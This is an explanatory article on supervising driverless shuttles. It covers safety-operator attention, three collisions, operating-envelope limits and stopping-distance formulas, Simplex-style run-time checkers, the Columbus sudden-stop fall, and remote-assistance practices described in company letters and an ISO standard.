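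Services can reduce the loss of attention by keeping stints short. Mcity limited its conductors to about three hours on the route. The Straits Times reports that Seng, in Punggol, starts at about 8 a.m., finishes at around 6.30 p.m. and gets up to stretch every two hours because he found sitting for so long uncomfortable. But based on Mackworth's results, most of the loss in attention would come well before the first stretch.

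### Three collisions with somebody on board

In each of these collisions, a trained person was in the vehicle with some means of stopping it. They failed in different ways.

#### Las Vegas, 2017

A Navya shuttle was on its first day of carrying passengers when a delivery lorry began to reverse across the street ahead of it. *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019), by the US transport accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that the shuttle detected the lorry at 45 m, began to slow down at 30 m and stopped about three metres away, as programmed. The attendant pressed an emergency stop button just before it stopped, when it was moving at less than 1 mph.

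The lorry kept coming. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the lorry's front tyre hit it. Nobody was hurt.

Eleven seconds is a long time compared with the reaction times above, and the attendant was paying full attention. He waved at the lorry driver and hit the window with his palm, but he lacked a useful control. The stop button could have no further effect. To sound the horn or drive the shuttle by hand, he needed a hand-held controller, which was in an enclosed storage space at one end of the cabin. He told investigators that he had considered switching to manual mode but had very little time, and that the mode was not meant for emergencies, which matched the operating company's policy.

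Navya could also watch the shuttle live from a round-the-clock control centre in Lyon. Staff there could technically have driven it, but they never did because the network delay would have made this unsafe.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's reversing and his expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away. It listed the attendant's inability to take manual control as a contributing factor. After the crash, the operating company told attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it within reach.

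#### Tempe, 2018

The car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona was being used by Uber to test its automated driving system, so this evidence comes from robotaxi development rather than from shuttles. The car was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h), over three times the speed of the shuttle in the example above.

The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The ADS first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 m away. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could only reduce the severity of a crash, and relied on the operator to take control at that point. Even an attentive person with the reaction time assumed above would have needed more than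 1.2 seconds.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up again about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian.

The Tempe crash is the strongest evidence both for having a person watch and against relying on that person. The machine failed for more than four seconds in a way a person looking at the road might well have noticed. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would likely have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works.

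Uber had weakened its protection against this. It had removed the second operator from its test cars, and although it could check on the remaining operator afterwards, it rarely did. It had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car, monitored operators' attention in real time and made the factory braking available again.

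Uber also changed the driving software. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new version would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber was assessing its own software and already knew the details of the crash. If the claim is right, better software would have started braking during the time the operator wasted.

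#### The Paralympic village, 2021

On 26 August 2021, a Toyota e-Palette shuttle hit Aramitsu Kitazono, a visually impaired judo athlete, at a junction in the athletes' village in Tokyo. He had cuts and bruises and had to withdraw from his event, according to Insurance Journal's *Toyota to Restart Paralympic Village Driverless Vehicles Following Accident* (2021).

According to the analysis that Toyota (2021) published four days later, the shuttle was turning right when it detected a person in the junction and stopped. The operator on board judged that it was safe and set the vehicle moving again, then checked the junction and began to slow down by hand. The sensors detected a pedestrian approaching and triggered the automatic brakes, and the operator applied the emergency brakes too, but the vehicle did not stop in time.

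Other early accounts differ slightly. Reuters' *Toyota halts all self-driving e-Palette vehicles after Olympic village accident* reports that Toyota's chief executive, Akio Toyoda, said the operator was turning the vehicle with a joystick and that it hit the athlete at 1 or 2 km/h. Tokyo police said the shuttle had first stopped for a security guard near the junction, according to carsales (2021), which cites The Japan Times.

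Martelaro and colleagues go further, writing that the operator overrode the system after wrongly assuming that the pedestrian could see the shuttle and would not cross. Toyota's analysis does not include that assumption, so it is safer to say only that the operator restarted a vehicle that had stopped by itself. Martelaro and colleagues sensibly add that calling this human error would be too simple, and they blame how the person and the automation worked together.

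Toyota similarly concluded that pedestrians, operators and guides, each acting alone, could not make the junction safe. The junction had no traffic lights and only two guides. The organizers increased the number of guides at junctions from 6 to more than 20. Toyota made the warning sound louder, added crew members, and switched acceleration, deceleration and stopping to manual control. Although the collision had followed a human decision, Toyota gave people more of the driving, presumably because it trusted them more than the software in such a crowd.

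### Hazards that leave time to act

A watcher can't do much about a pedestrian who steps out 10 m ahead or a steering fault that takes effect in under a second, so the vehicle has to handle these itself, whoever is on board. A watcher can help with hazards that develop over many seconds, such as a lorry reversing towards a stopped shuttle, water collecting on the road, or a crowd spilling off the pavement after a match.

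Many of these hazards don't require continuous monitoring. If the shuttle has stopped at a marshal or a blocked lane, it can signal for help and wait. But the Las Vegas shuttle had stopped correctly, so its software registered no problem to report. An operator that removes the attendant needs another way to handle such cases. For instance, the vehicle could sound its horn and alert the control centre when something approaches it while it is stationary. With eleven seconds to sound the horn, a remote supervisor would have had a reasonable chance of preventing the collision.

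The Tempe crash is a harder case for supervision by limits. The danger developed over more than five seconds, so an attentive person could have helped, but the ADS did not recognize the danger and would not have alerted anyone. Removing the watcher means losing the chance to catch such errors. How much that matters depends on how often the ADS makes them and how often a real watcher would notice them an hour into a shift.

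Both rates probably change over the life of a service. Mistakes should be most common on unfamiliar roads. Both vehicles in the two near misses in Punggol on 5 November 2026 were testing new routes, according to CNA's *Punggol residents concerned about AV safety after two near misses*. Continuous monitoring in short stints makes sense while a route is new, because there is plenty to notice. As the ADS improves, the watcher sees fewer mistakes, gets less practice at dealing with them and becomes less likely to catch the next one.

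## What limits define the operating envelope, and what keeps the shuttle inside it?

A shuttle that nobody watches has to deal with sudden hazards itself, but staff can decide beforehand how fast it may go, how close it may pass to people and when it must stay in the depot. These limits make up its operating envelope, within which it may drive without anyone's approval. They protect people only if the shuttle can detect when it breaks one and some part of the vehicle then slows or stops it.

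### The limits for one route

In this example, a shuttle runs a 1.5 km campus loop. It leaves a busy station forecourt, drives down a street with parked cars and a pedestrian crossing, passes through one junction and returns along an open road. The table shows limits that an operator might choose. The wind and temperature figures come from the EasyMile EZ10 Gen 3 user guide, which Hong, Klauer and colleagues (2022) summarize in *Evaluation Tools for Low-Speed Automated Vehicle (LSAV) Transit Readiness of the Area*. The other values are illustrative.

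| Limit | Value on this route | Measured with | Set by | What the shuttle does at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | Within 30 cm of the mapped line | Satellite signals, and lidar matched to the map | Site engineers | Stops in its lane |
| Speed | 10 km/h on the forecourt, 15 km/h past parked cars, 20 km/h elsewhere | Wheel sensors | Site engineers | Brakes to the limit |
| Clearance | 1 m from people, 50 cm from fixed objects | Lidar | Site engineers | Slows down, then stops |
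| Braking | 1.5 m/s² normally, 3 m/s² in an emergency | Motion sensors | Manufacturer | Saves a recording for staff |
| Weather | −10 to 45 °C, wind up to 50 km/h, no heavy rain | Thermometer, rain sensor, local weather station | Manufacturer, then operator | Drives to the next stop and waits |
| Sensor health | Every lidar detects mapped landmarks 30 m away | Self-tests | Manufacturer | Slows down or stops |
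| Position accuracy | Error below 10 cm | Comparison of satellite, lidar and wheel measurements | Manufacturer | Stops in its lane |
| Connection | No gap longer than 20 seconds | A test message every second | Operator | Slows down, then stops |
| Manoeuvres | Follow the lane, stop, pull in and out of stops; no overtaking or reversing | Comparison of the planned path with a list | Manufacturer and operator | Waits and asks for help |

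Some of these limits depend on each other. The EZ10 is about 1.8 m wide, so in a 3 m lane it has 60 cm to spare on each side. If it may drift 30 cm from its line and its position estimate is 10 cm wrong, it could be 40 cm off and still be in its lane. If tall buildings blocked the satellite signals and the error grew to 40 cm, the shuttle could be 70 cm off and outside its lane while its measurements showed it inside.

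A manufacturer's weather limits describe what the vehicle can tolerate, and an operator may need stricter ones. EasyMile's guide permits about 1 cm of snow or ice on the road, but warns that slippery ground may cause emergency stops. It also permits about 1 cm of standing water at 20 km/h and 2 cm at 10 km/h, so this limit varies with speed.

Before a service starts, somebody has to compare the conditions the vehicle was designed for, called its operational design domain (ODD), with those on the route. Fischer, Hartmann and Bahn (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, give a hypothetical motorway example in *Simulationsbasierte Absicherung und Betriebsbereichsgenehmigung von automatisierten Fahrzeugen*. The vehicle's ODD allows up to 95 km/h and 0.5 mm of rain. The proposed road allows 100 km/h and gets an average of 1.5 mm of rain a day, so the vehicle could not run on many days. The researchers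 point out that authorities have no established method for checking by simulation whether a vehicle's ODD matches a route.

Setting a limit can also require judgement. German law requires a driverless vehicle to bring itself to a minimal risk condition if it loses its radio connection, but Fischer and colleagues ask how long it may drive without one. They favour a proposal from the VDA, the German car industry association, to start a timer when the connection drops and set graded responses for gaps of under 10 seconds, 10 to 20 seconds, and longer. For example, an operator could let the shuttle continue for the first 10 seconds, slow it down for the next 10, and then stop it.

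### A speed limit from the distance known to be clear

The speed limits in the table need a reason behind them. The stopping-distance formula gives the road a shuttle needs at a certain speed. To set a limit, engineers turn it round. They start with the distance d that the sensors can confirm is clear, and solve for the highest speed v at which the shuttle can stop within it:

v = −at + √((at)² + 2ad)

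As before, t is the time before braking starts and a is the deceleration. Suppose a parked van hides part of the street, so the shuttle can confirm only 10 m of clear road. With t = 0.3 s and a = 3 m/s², the speed limit is 6.9 m/s, or about 25 km/h. With gentler braking of 1.5 m/s², it is about 18 km/h. An engineer who wants some margin might round that down to the 15 km/h in the table.

| Clear distance | Limit when braking at 3 m/s² | Limit when braking at 1.5 m/s² |
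|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 6 km/h | 5 km/h |
| 5 m | 17 km/h | 12 km/h |
| 10 m | 25 km/h | 18 km/h |
| 20 m | 36 km/h | 26 km/h |

The first row is useful for driving in fog or dust, which EasyMile's guide permits with visibility down to about 1 m. If the sensors could detect obstacles only within that distance, the shuttle would have to move at little more than walking pace.

The calculation also depends on the brakes working. Strauß and colleagues, the Continental team, wanted the backup brakes to be stronger than the normal ones, reaching at least 5 m/s² if the shuttle normally brakes at up to 3.5 m/s², because the shuttle keeps moving while it detects that the main brakes have failed. At 20 km/h, it needs 4.4 m to stop at 3.5 m/s². If detecting the failure takes 0.2 seconds, it has 3.3 m left to stop in and must brake at about 4.7 m/s². They also wanted regular self-tests of the backup, since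 a fault in rarely used brakes could go unnoticed.

The most questionable assumption is that a clear road will stay clear. At 20 km/h, a shuttle braking at 3 m/s² takes about 2.2 seconds to stop, including its reaction time. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers 3.2 m in that time. To be certain of never hitting a pedestrian, the shuttle would have to treat anyone within 3.2 m of its path as already in front of it. Slowing to 10 km/h reduces this distance to 1.8 m, but on a street with a pavement beside the lane, the shuttle would still stop for every bus queue. Engineers therefore have to assume that most people on the pavement will stay there.

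A slow shuttle may be unable to cross a main road safely. Columbus, Ohio, abandoned a planned shuttle route for this reason, according to the local broadcaster WOSU (2021). For illustration, a 4 m shuttle crossing a 20 m road at 15 km/h would need nearly six seconds, during which a car at 70 km/h would travel about 112 m. A sensible operating envelope would exclude such roads.

### What the shuttle may assume about other vehicles

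A safe following distance depends on how hard the car ahead might brake. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, turned assumptions like this into rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). No vehicle can avoid every crash, because a car boxed in by traffic can do nothing if another swerves into it. The rules are therefore meant to ensure that an automated vehicle never causes a crash and allows for reasonable mistakes by others.

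For two vehicles travelling in the same direction in one lane, the minimum following distance is:

d = vρ + ½gρ² + (v + gρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here v is the rear vehicle's speed and u is the front vehicle's speed. ρ is the rear vehicle's response time, g is its maximum acceleration during that time, and b is its minimum braking deceleration afterwards. B is the front vehicle's maximum braking deceleration. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

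The first two terms give the distance the rear vehicle covers before it responds, on the pessimistic assumption that it accelerates the whole time. The third is the rear vehicle's braking distance, and the last is the front vehicle's.

Suppose a shuttle and the car ahead are both travelling at 20 km/h. With ρ = 0.3 s, g = 1 m/s², b = 3 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the shuttle must stay at least 5.5 m behind. If it brakes at only 1.5 m/s², it needs 11.2 m.

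When the gap becomes too short, the shuttle has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it is stationary, it must not set off. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a vehicle that follows these rules will never hit the one in front, provided the front vehicle doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over*, a 2023 case study in formally verifying RSS, also states the rules as theorems. It treats vehicles moving towards each other as a separate case, because both drivers then have to brake.

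The proof depends on B, the hardest the car ahead can brake, which the shuttle can't know. A higher value is safer but requires longer gaps. If B is infinite, the shuttle must treat the car ahead as though it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject an infinite value because normal traffic could not flow, and they want regulators to set reasonable values.

Their objection is much weaker for shuttles. At 20 km/h, assuming that the car ahead could stop instantly adds only 1.9 m to the gap in the example, compared with 48 m at 100 km/h. A shuttle operator can therefore use the most cautious assumption, though a longer gap may tempt other drivers to pull into it. Hong and colleagues warn that drivers may overtake a slow shuttle illegally or turn in front of it, forcing it to stop suddenly.

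RSS would not have prevented the Las Vegas collision, because the stationary shuttle had already done everything that these distance rules require.

### A checker that can overrule the planner

The software that plans the shuttle's path usually relies on machine learning, and nobody can prove that such software will always keep to the limits. Engineers can add a simpler program that checks each plan and can overrule it. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered this design, which he called the Simplex architecture. Checking a system this way while it runs is called run-time assurance.

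The design has three parts. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, a 2025 paper, describes a main controller that may be complex and adaptive and needs no safety guarantee, a simpler fallback controller that does need one, and a decision module that switches between them. On a shuttle, they would work together like this:

1. The main software proposes a path and a speed.
2. The checker works out where the shuttle would be a moment later if it followed this plan.
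3. It compares the path, speed and clearance there with the limits, and calculates whether the shuttle could still stop before the nearest obstacle.
4. If the plan passes, its commands go to the steering, brakes and motors.
5. If it fails, the checker switches to the fallback controller, which brings the shuttle to a stop.
6. Once the shuttle is safely inside its limits, the checker may return control to the main software, or wait for a member of staff to release it.

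The checker has to act before the shuttle reaches a limit. The 2020 paper *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes admissible states, which break no rule, from recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the system safe. A shuttle travelling at 20 km/h toward a wall 3 m away is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because the shuttle needs 5.1 m to stop after the brakes engage.

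A common solution is to shrink the recoverable region by the most the shuttle's state can change in one cycle of the checker. If the checker runs ten times a second, a shuttle at 20 km/h moves 56 cm between checks, so it must always have at least that much spare distance.

Engineers disagree about how much to prove about the fallback. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2021 introduction, some put most of their effort into verifying the fallback and the switch. Others avoid assumptions about the fallback by keeping a recent safe trajectory ready. For a shuttle, this could mean that every plan must end in a complete stop. If the next plan failed the check, the shuttle would finish the previous one and stop.

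#### A laser field as the checker

The simplest version on a shuttle is a protective field. A laser scanner, separate from the main software's sensors, measures distances in an area in front of the bumper. If anything appears there, the shuttle brakes, whatever the main software has planned. Engineers make the field as wide as the shuttle plus a margin, and at least as long as its stopping distance. The stopping distance under emergency braking is 2.1 m at 10 km/h and 6.8 m at 20 km/h, so the field has to lengthen as the shuttle speeds up. Continental's engineers kept the original safety lasers on their EZ10.

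A protective field works equally well for a child, a suitcase and an object that the ADS has misclassified, because it doesn't depend on recognizing the object. This addresses the kind of failure that worried people about removing the safety operator, at least for objects the scanner can detect in time.

#### How well a checker works

Some evidence comes from simulation, though for cars rather than shuttles. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) used a lidar-based checker guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + c, where k and c depend on the sensor and the detection method. With illustrative values of k = 0.03 and c = 20 cm, the checker would guarantee detection of an 80 cm toddler at 20 m, but of a 50 cm dog only within 10 m. If the shuttle must never hit the dog, the formula above limits it to 25 km/h, assuming emergency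 braking.

In the first test, the researchers made the main software miss an obstacle in the car's lane. The car hit the obstacle in all ten runs without a checker and stopped every time with one.

In the second test, the obstacle was in the next lane, and the car could safely have driven past. The basic checker treated everything in view as a threat, and the car hit nothing but completed its route in only one of ten runs. When the researchers let the checker use the main software's lane detection, it responded to most of these obstacles by easing off the accelerator instead of braking, and the car completed seven of ten runs, again without hitting anything.

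These results are encouraging, but the tests used stationary obstacles and assumed that every sensor worked. The researchers say that handling people and vehicles that cross the car's path is still an open problem. This is probably the most important case for a campus shuttle.

### Choosing where to stop

The checker's last resort is to stop the shuttle. If one of the shuttle's lidars fails a self-test on the street of parked cars but the other sensors still cover the road ahead, the shuttle can slow down, drive to the next safe place, turn on its hazard lights and stop. It then applies the parking brake, alerts the control centre and tells the passengers what is happening. This process is called a minimal risk manoeuvre, and the state the shuttle ends in is called a minimal risk condition.

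The more serious a fault is, the fewer ways the shuttle has to respond. Strauß and colleagues describe three kinds of emergency stop, depending roughly on speed. Below 15 km/h, the shuttle applies no steering force and brakes to a standstill. In towns, at up to 70 km/h, it stays in its lane and follows a preset steering and braking profile. At higher speeds, it should reach an emergency lane. The team used the second kind for its 30 km/h prototype.

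These stops also help when a safety operator is present. A standing operator may be unable to reach the emergency button when the vehicle brakes or swerves hard, which is one reason the Continental team made some of the stops automatic.

Stopping can itself be dangerous. A shuttle that stops on a level crossing may be hit by a train, and it is also unsafe to stop on tram tracks, at junctions, across the exit from a fire station or just after a blind bend. Engineers can mark these places as no-stop zones on the map and allow the shuttle to enter only when its systems are healthy and there is room to leave on the far side. The ComfortDelGro shuttle that stopped in a yellow box in Punggol shows that no-stop zones don't always work.

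A fault may also develop inside a no-stop zone. A 4 m shuttle crossing a 15 m junction at 10 km/h needs about seven seconds to clear it, so its fallback would have to steer and drive for at least that long, using sensors that the fault has not affected. A fallback that can only brake in a straight line can't do this. An operator with such a shuttle should choose a route with few no-stop zones, or persuade the authorities to install traffic signals.

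Even after the shuttle stops safely, someone may still be needed at the roadside. Fischer and colleagues note that German traffic rules require a warning triangle, which the vehicle cannot put out. If nobody is on board, the operator needs another way to warn approaching drivers until a technician arrives.

### How a shuttle can leave its envelope unnoticed

Some limits depend on conditions that are hard to measure. A shuttle can measure the air temperature, but it may be able to detect a slippery road only when it brakes. Operators therefore use substitutes, such as Mcity's rule about continuous use of the windscreen wipers. On a dry, freezing morning, the wipers would be off even if the road were icy.

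The complexity of a street is even harder to measure. Hong and colleagues studied an EZ10 shuttle in Fairfax County, Virginia, between October 2020 and May 2021. The project team chose a route that people needed for transport instead of keeping to a restricted ODD, and expected the safety operator to step in when the automation could not handle the road. The shuttle drove more slowly than expected, often dropped out of automated mode and regularly needed the operator. The researchers concluded that it was not yet working at Level 4 on moderately complex routes. No sensor on the vehicle measures "moderate complexity", so staff have to judge it before the service starts.

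Leaving the envelope undetected is more dangerous than a failure that sets off an alarm. If dirt gradually covers a lidar, for example, its range might fall from 30 m to 8 m. Objects more than 8 m away would then disappear from the data, so the road would look clear and the shuttle would continue at 20 km/h.

The landmark test in the table helps guard against this. If the map shows a lamp post 30 m ahead and the lidar doesn't detect it, either the map or the sensor is wrong. The shuttle should treat the unseen stretch as blocked until it has determined which. The operator has to rely on route inspections and reports from local people to learn of changes the vehicle can't detect, such as a school that has moved its entrance.

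#### Faults that affect both planner and checker

A checker gives little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the software it checks. For example, if both get their lidar data through the same filter, and the filter removes the points from a child because they look like rain, neither will detect her.

Bansal and colleagues analyse this case. In their basic design, the checker takes nothing from the main software, so an error that makes the main software miss an obstacle can't reach the vehicle's controls. That guarantee no longer holds if the checker also uses the faulty earlier stage. For example, if the fault spreads to the checker half the time, and the planner acts on the missed detection nine times out of ten, the vehicle will act on the error in 45 per cent of such cases. The researchers therefore forbid the checker from using anything that the main obstacle detector depends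 on.

The design does allow the checker to use lane detection, because neither detector depends on the other. But both use the same cameras and lidar and belong to the same driving model, so a real operator should test whether they tend to fail together. If both fail, the checker may mistake an obstacle directly ahead for one in the next lane and ignore it.

The computer running the checks can also fail. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, a 2017 paper, points out that a Simplex system is safe only if the checker and the fallback controller run in every cycle. An operating system crash that stops either one removes the protection. Continental designed the brake system to start an emergency stop if the control unit failed, which had the same effect as the checker finding a problem.

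### The fall in Columbus

A checker can also injure someone by stopping the shuttle unnecessarily. On 20 February 2020, a shuttle in Columbus pulled away from a stop with two passengers, then stopped suddenly at 7.1 mph (11 km/h). One passenger slid from her seat to the floor and sought medical attention. The shuttle was one of two EasyMile vehicles in the Linden LEAP, a service the city had launched in a residential area about two weeks earlier.

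EasyMile found that the steering had deviated slightly from the software's command. Smart Columbus' *Connected Electric Autonomous Vehicles (CEAV)* (2024), an account by the city's transport programme, compares this to a steering wheel slipping in a car. The shuttle can keep driving only while every rule in its "safety chain" holds. The deviation broke one of those rules, so the shuttle stopped as programmed.

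The city suspended both shuttles. On 25 February, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, stopped 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states from carrying passengers while it examined their technology and operation. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the shuttles could still drive without passengers.

NHTSA had strong control over these vehicles because they could not operate without its exemption from federal safety standards. They needed one because they had no steering wheel or brake pedals. Many other driverless vehicles in the country also needed exemptions. Between 2016 and 2024, NHTSA exempted 347 imported driverless vehicles for 295 research and demonstration projects.

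In May 2020, NHTSA approved EasyMile's plan to resume carrying passengers. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Lets Self-Driving Shuttle Resume Carrying People* reports that the plan had six corrective actions, which NHTSA considered sufficient to reduce the risk from a sudden stop. They included a software update to prevent the conditions that had led to the earlier stop. The companies also had to install seat belts, keep passengers from standing, warn them about sudden stops and give attendants more safety and emergency training. NHTSA would review a plan from each importer before its shuttles could carry people.

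Smart Columbus lists further measures in the plan, including a second hand-held control for the operator and checks on the operator's performance. A separate review panel convened by the city added its own rules. After an incident, staff should generally leave the shuttle in place until a supervisor or the police tell them to move it, and then drive it by hand. This preserves evidence but could be the wrong instruction if the shuttle has stopped on a junction.

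The Linden LEAP never returned to ordinary passenger service. The U.S. Department of Transportation reports that 50 people rode it in the two weeks it carried passengers, and that it delivered about 100 boxes of food a week between July 2020 and April 2021. The department attributes the switch from passengers to food to the pandemic.

#### What the checker got wrong

EasyMile's *Low Speed Emergency Stop for Safety Triggers Partial US Suspension* calls the stop "the safest response", but the company also changed the command that had caused it. None of these accounts gives the size of the steering deviation or how hard the shuttle braked, so the company's claim is difficult to judge.

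A sudden stop may be right for a steering fault at 30 km/h, but at 11 km/h there is usually more time. A shuttle braking from that speed stops in 1.7 m at 3 m/s² and in 3.4 m at 1.5 m/s². If the road ahead and on both sides was clear, braking more gently would probably have been safer for the passengers. Strauß and colleagues made a similar distinction in their prototype. A mismatch in the power supply readings or a press of the door's emergency button caused a soft stop, while a steering fault caused a full one.

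The rules for a checker should specify how hard to brake for each violation, as well as when to brake. They should also account for who is on board, because emergency braking that is acceptable for passengers wearing seat belts may throw a standing passenger to the floor.

Removing every false alarm isn't realistic. In its May 2020 statement, Smart Columbus said that small or unseen objects, the distribution of weight in the shuttle and the condition of the road could cause it to brake. Its longer account mentions insects and exhaust fumes. EasyMile changed its rules to make sudden stops rarer, but the city warned passengers that they would still happen. Loosening a rule is also risky because the next steering deviation might be a real fault, so someone independent should approve such a change.

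*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, a 2026 paper on Simplex systems, identifies the central difficulty as making the switching rule safe without making it so cautious that the system performs badly. Frequent false alarms can also make people work around the checker. Hong and colleagues report that safety operators in several American projects took control more often over time, perhaps to avoid a hard stop.

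### When the shuttle can't tell a person from an object

Better recognition would prevent many needless stops, because the shuttle could drive through a cloud of exhaust and still stop for a child. German law also requires some ability to tell people from other things, because a driverless vehicle's accident avoidance system must give human life priority over everything else when it can't avoid harm altogether.

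Fischer and colleagues say that reliably distinguishing people from objects currently takes a lot of effort. They propose that the authorities approve speed-dependent approaches. The proposal is a single line on a slide and doesn't explain how this would work. Presumably, a vehicle that drives slowly enough to stop for any obstacle would not have to identify it first.

Treating every object as a person makes sense on the forecourt of the campus loop. At 10 km/h, with gentle braking of 1.5 m/s², the shuttle stops in 3.4 m, so passengers would still get a fairly smooth ride. A mistake like the one in Tempe, where the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, would matter much less because the shuttle would brake in every case.

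Driving slowly can't compensate for an object that the sensors miss, or for someone who steps out within the shuttle's stopping distance. The shuttle would also stop for plastic bags and pigeons, which other drivers might not expect. Fischer and colleagues add that German rules currently hold a slow vehicle to the same basic requirements as a fast one.

This approach would also make the trip considerably longer. At 10 km/h the whole loop would take nine minutes without stops, compared with about 18 minutes on foot. An operator would more likely use it on the forecourt and beside the parked cars. Elsewhere, the operator would need evidence of reliable recognition before letting the shuttle drive at 20 km/h without stopping for every bird.

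## What does the remote supervisor do when the shuttle stops and asks?

The campus shuttle in the example above may follow its lane but may not overtake. If a delivery van blocks the lane, the shuttle must stop and ask the remote supervisor for permission to go round it. The supervisor has to decide whether to allow this one exception to the operating envelope, probably from a few camera views and with passengers waiting.

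Much of the public information about such requests comes from an inquiry by the US senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026. May Mobility is the closest of the seven to a shuttle operator because it works with transit authorities as well as ride-hailing firms. Waymo, Zoox, Motional and Tesla run robotaxis, Nuro develops driving systems for other companies' vehicles, and Aurora runs driverless lorries. Each company replied in its own letter, and Aurora's is published as *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). The companies were describing their own systems to a critic, so the letters are better evidence of what they intend than of how well their systems work.

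### One request from start to finish

The ADS asks for help when it finds that every path past the van crosses the centre line, which the shuttle's limits forbid. May Mobility's letter describes a similar trigger. The company's remote agents suggest driving choices, or approve ones the vehicle proposes, when those choices may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour.

The shuttle stops a few metres behind the van before it sends a request. Motional says its vehicles also stop first, and that most requests come from vehicles that are stationary or moving very slowly. Waymo's vehicles sometimes send requests even when they could confidently proceed, and they keep making their own decisions while they wait. According to Waymo's letter, the automated driving system resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers.

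The shuttle then sends its position, live video and a proposed path round the van. The supervisor needs to see both the video and what the ADS has detected. If the video shows a cyclist but the display has no marker on her, the supervisor can tell that the ADS has missed her. Zoox gives its remote staff this kind of view, along with sound from outside and the vehicle's planned actions.

The supervisor can approve the path, suggest another or leave the shuttle where it is. At Motional, an agent might suggest two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pick-up area. On the campus street, the supervisor sees the van driver unloading boxes and a car coming the other way. The supervisor waits eight seconds for the car to pass, then approves the path.

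Before the shuttle moves, the ADS checks the approved path against what its sensors currently detect. May Mobility's ADS can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. Waymo describes a vehicle that held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. As Shi and colleagues' framework implies, the supervisor should still watch until the shuttle is back in its lane.

Finally, the system saves a record. May Mobility logs every proposal in the vehicle's log, creates a ticket for someone to review it, and records the agents' screens throughout their shifts. When a session could have gone better, staff turn it into a simulation for training. Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the remote assistance software, and links the recording to that person.

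These records can also help engineers adjust the envelope. If the shuttle asks about a delivery van at the same place every Tuesday, the operator might approve a standing exception there or persuade the delivery company to park elsewhere. Motional says that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6 per cent now, because its vehicles have got better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles.

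Those are shares of a total that Motional did not give. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the inquiry report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help. Waymo argued that the number of requests is not material because so many resolve themselves. That is a fair point about requests, but Markey had also asked how often a person's input changes the vehicle's plan, and Waymo withheld that too. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can estimate how many chances its staff have to make a mistake.

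### When to advise and when to drive

An international standard covers remote support for shuttles. *Intelligent transport systems* (2025), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), applies to Level 4 vehicles that travel at up to 32 km/h on predefined routes. It lists six situations in which a vehicle might need help.

| Situation | What the shuttle cannot do alone | Recommended help |
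|---|---|---|
| Leaving a bus bay | Detect everything behind and around it | Assistance |
| Entering a junction without signals | Detect traffic coming from the sides | Assistance |
| Entering a junction with signals | Read the signal | Assistance |
| Entering a junction with signals and crossing traffic | Read the signal and detect traffic from the sides | Assistance |
| Meeting an obstacle in its lane | Find a path past it | Assistance or remote driving |
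| Sudden fog or heavy rain | Detect hazards reliably | Remote driving |

The first four are planned, so an operator knows where on the route they will happen. The standard leaves out left turns across oncoming traffic because they are complex and would put a heavy workload on the assistant.

Remote assistance is available only while the ADS is active, and remote driving only while it is on standby, so the ADS and a remote driver never steer at the same time. If the ADS cannot determine which kind of help it needs, it requests assistance first and requests remote driving only if assistance does not solve the problem.

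The shuttle must be stopped when remote driving starts and when it ends. Remote driving may last at most 60 seconds, at no more than 6 km/h, so the remote driver can move the shuttle about 100 m at most. In fog, the remote driver first has to confirm that the cameras show enough of the road, then drives the shuttle to the nearest place where it can pull off.

Under ISO's approach, the system must constantly receive and display data from the vehicle while it is active, but the person monitors this data "as required". This fits envelope supervision well.

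Tesla allows more remote driving than this. In its letter, Tesla says staff may take direct control as a last resort, but only of a vehicle moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla wants to be able to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. The software checks the connection and the vehicle's condition before it accepts any command. The 16 km/h maximum is more than two and a half times the limit in the ISO standard, although that standard does not cover robotaxis that choose their own routes.

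Waymo has a much narrower tool that can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, to get out of a lane on a fast road. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox say their remote staff cannot drive the vehicles at all. For a campus shuttle, the ISO limits seem a reasonable compromise because they would let an operator clear a junction but not finish the trip by remote control.

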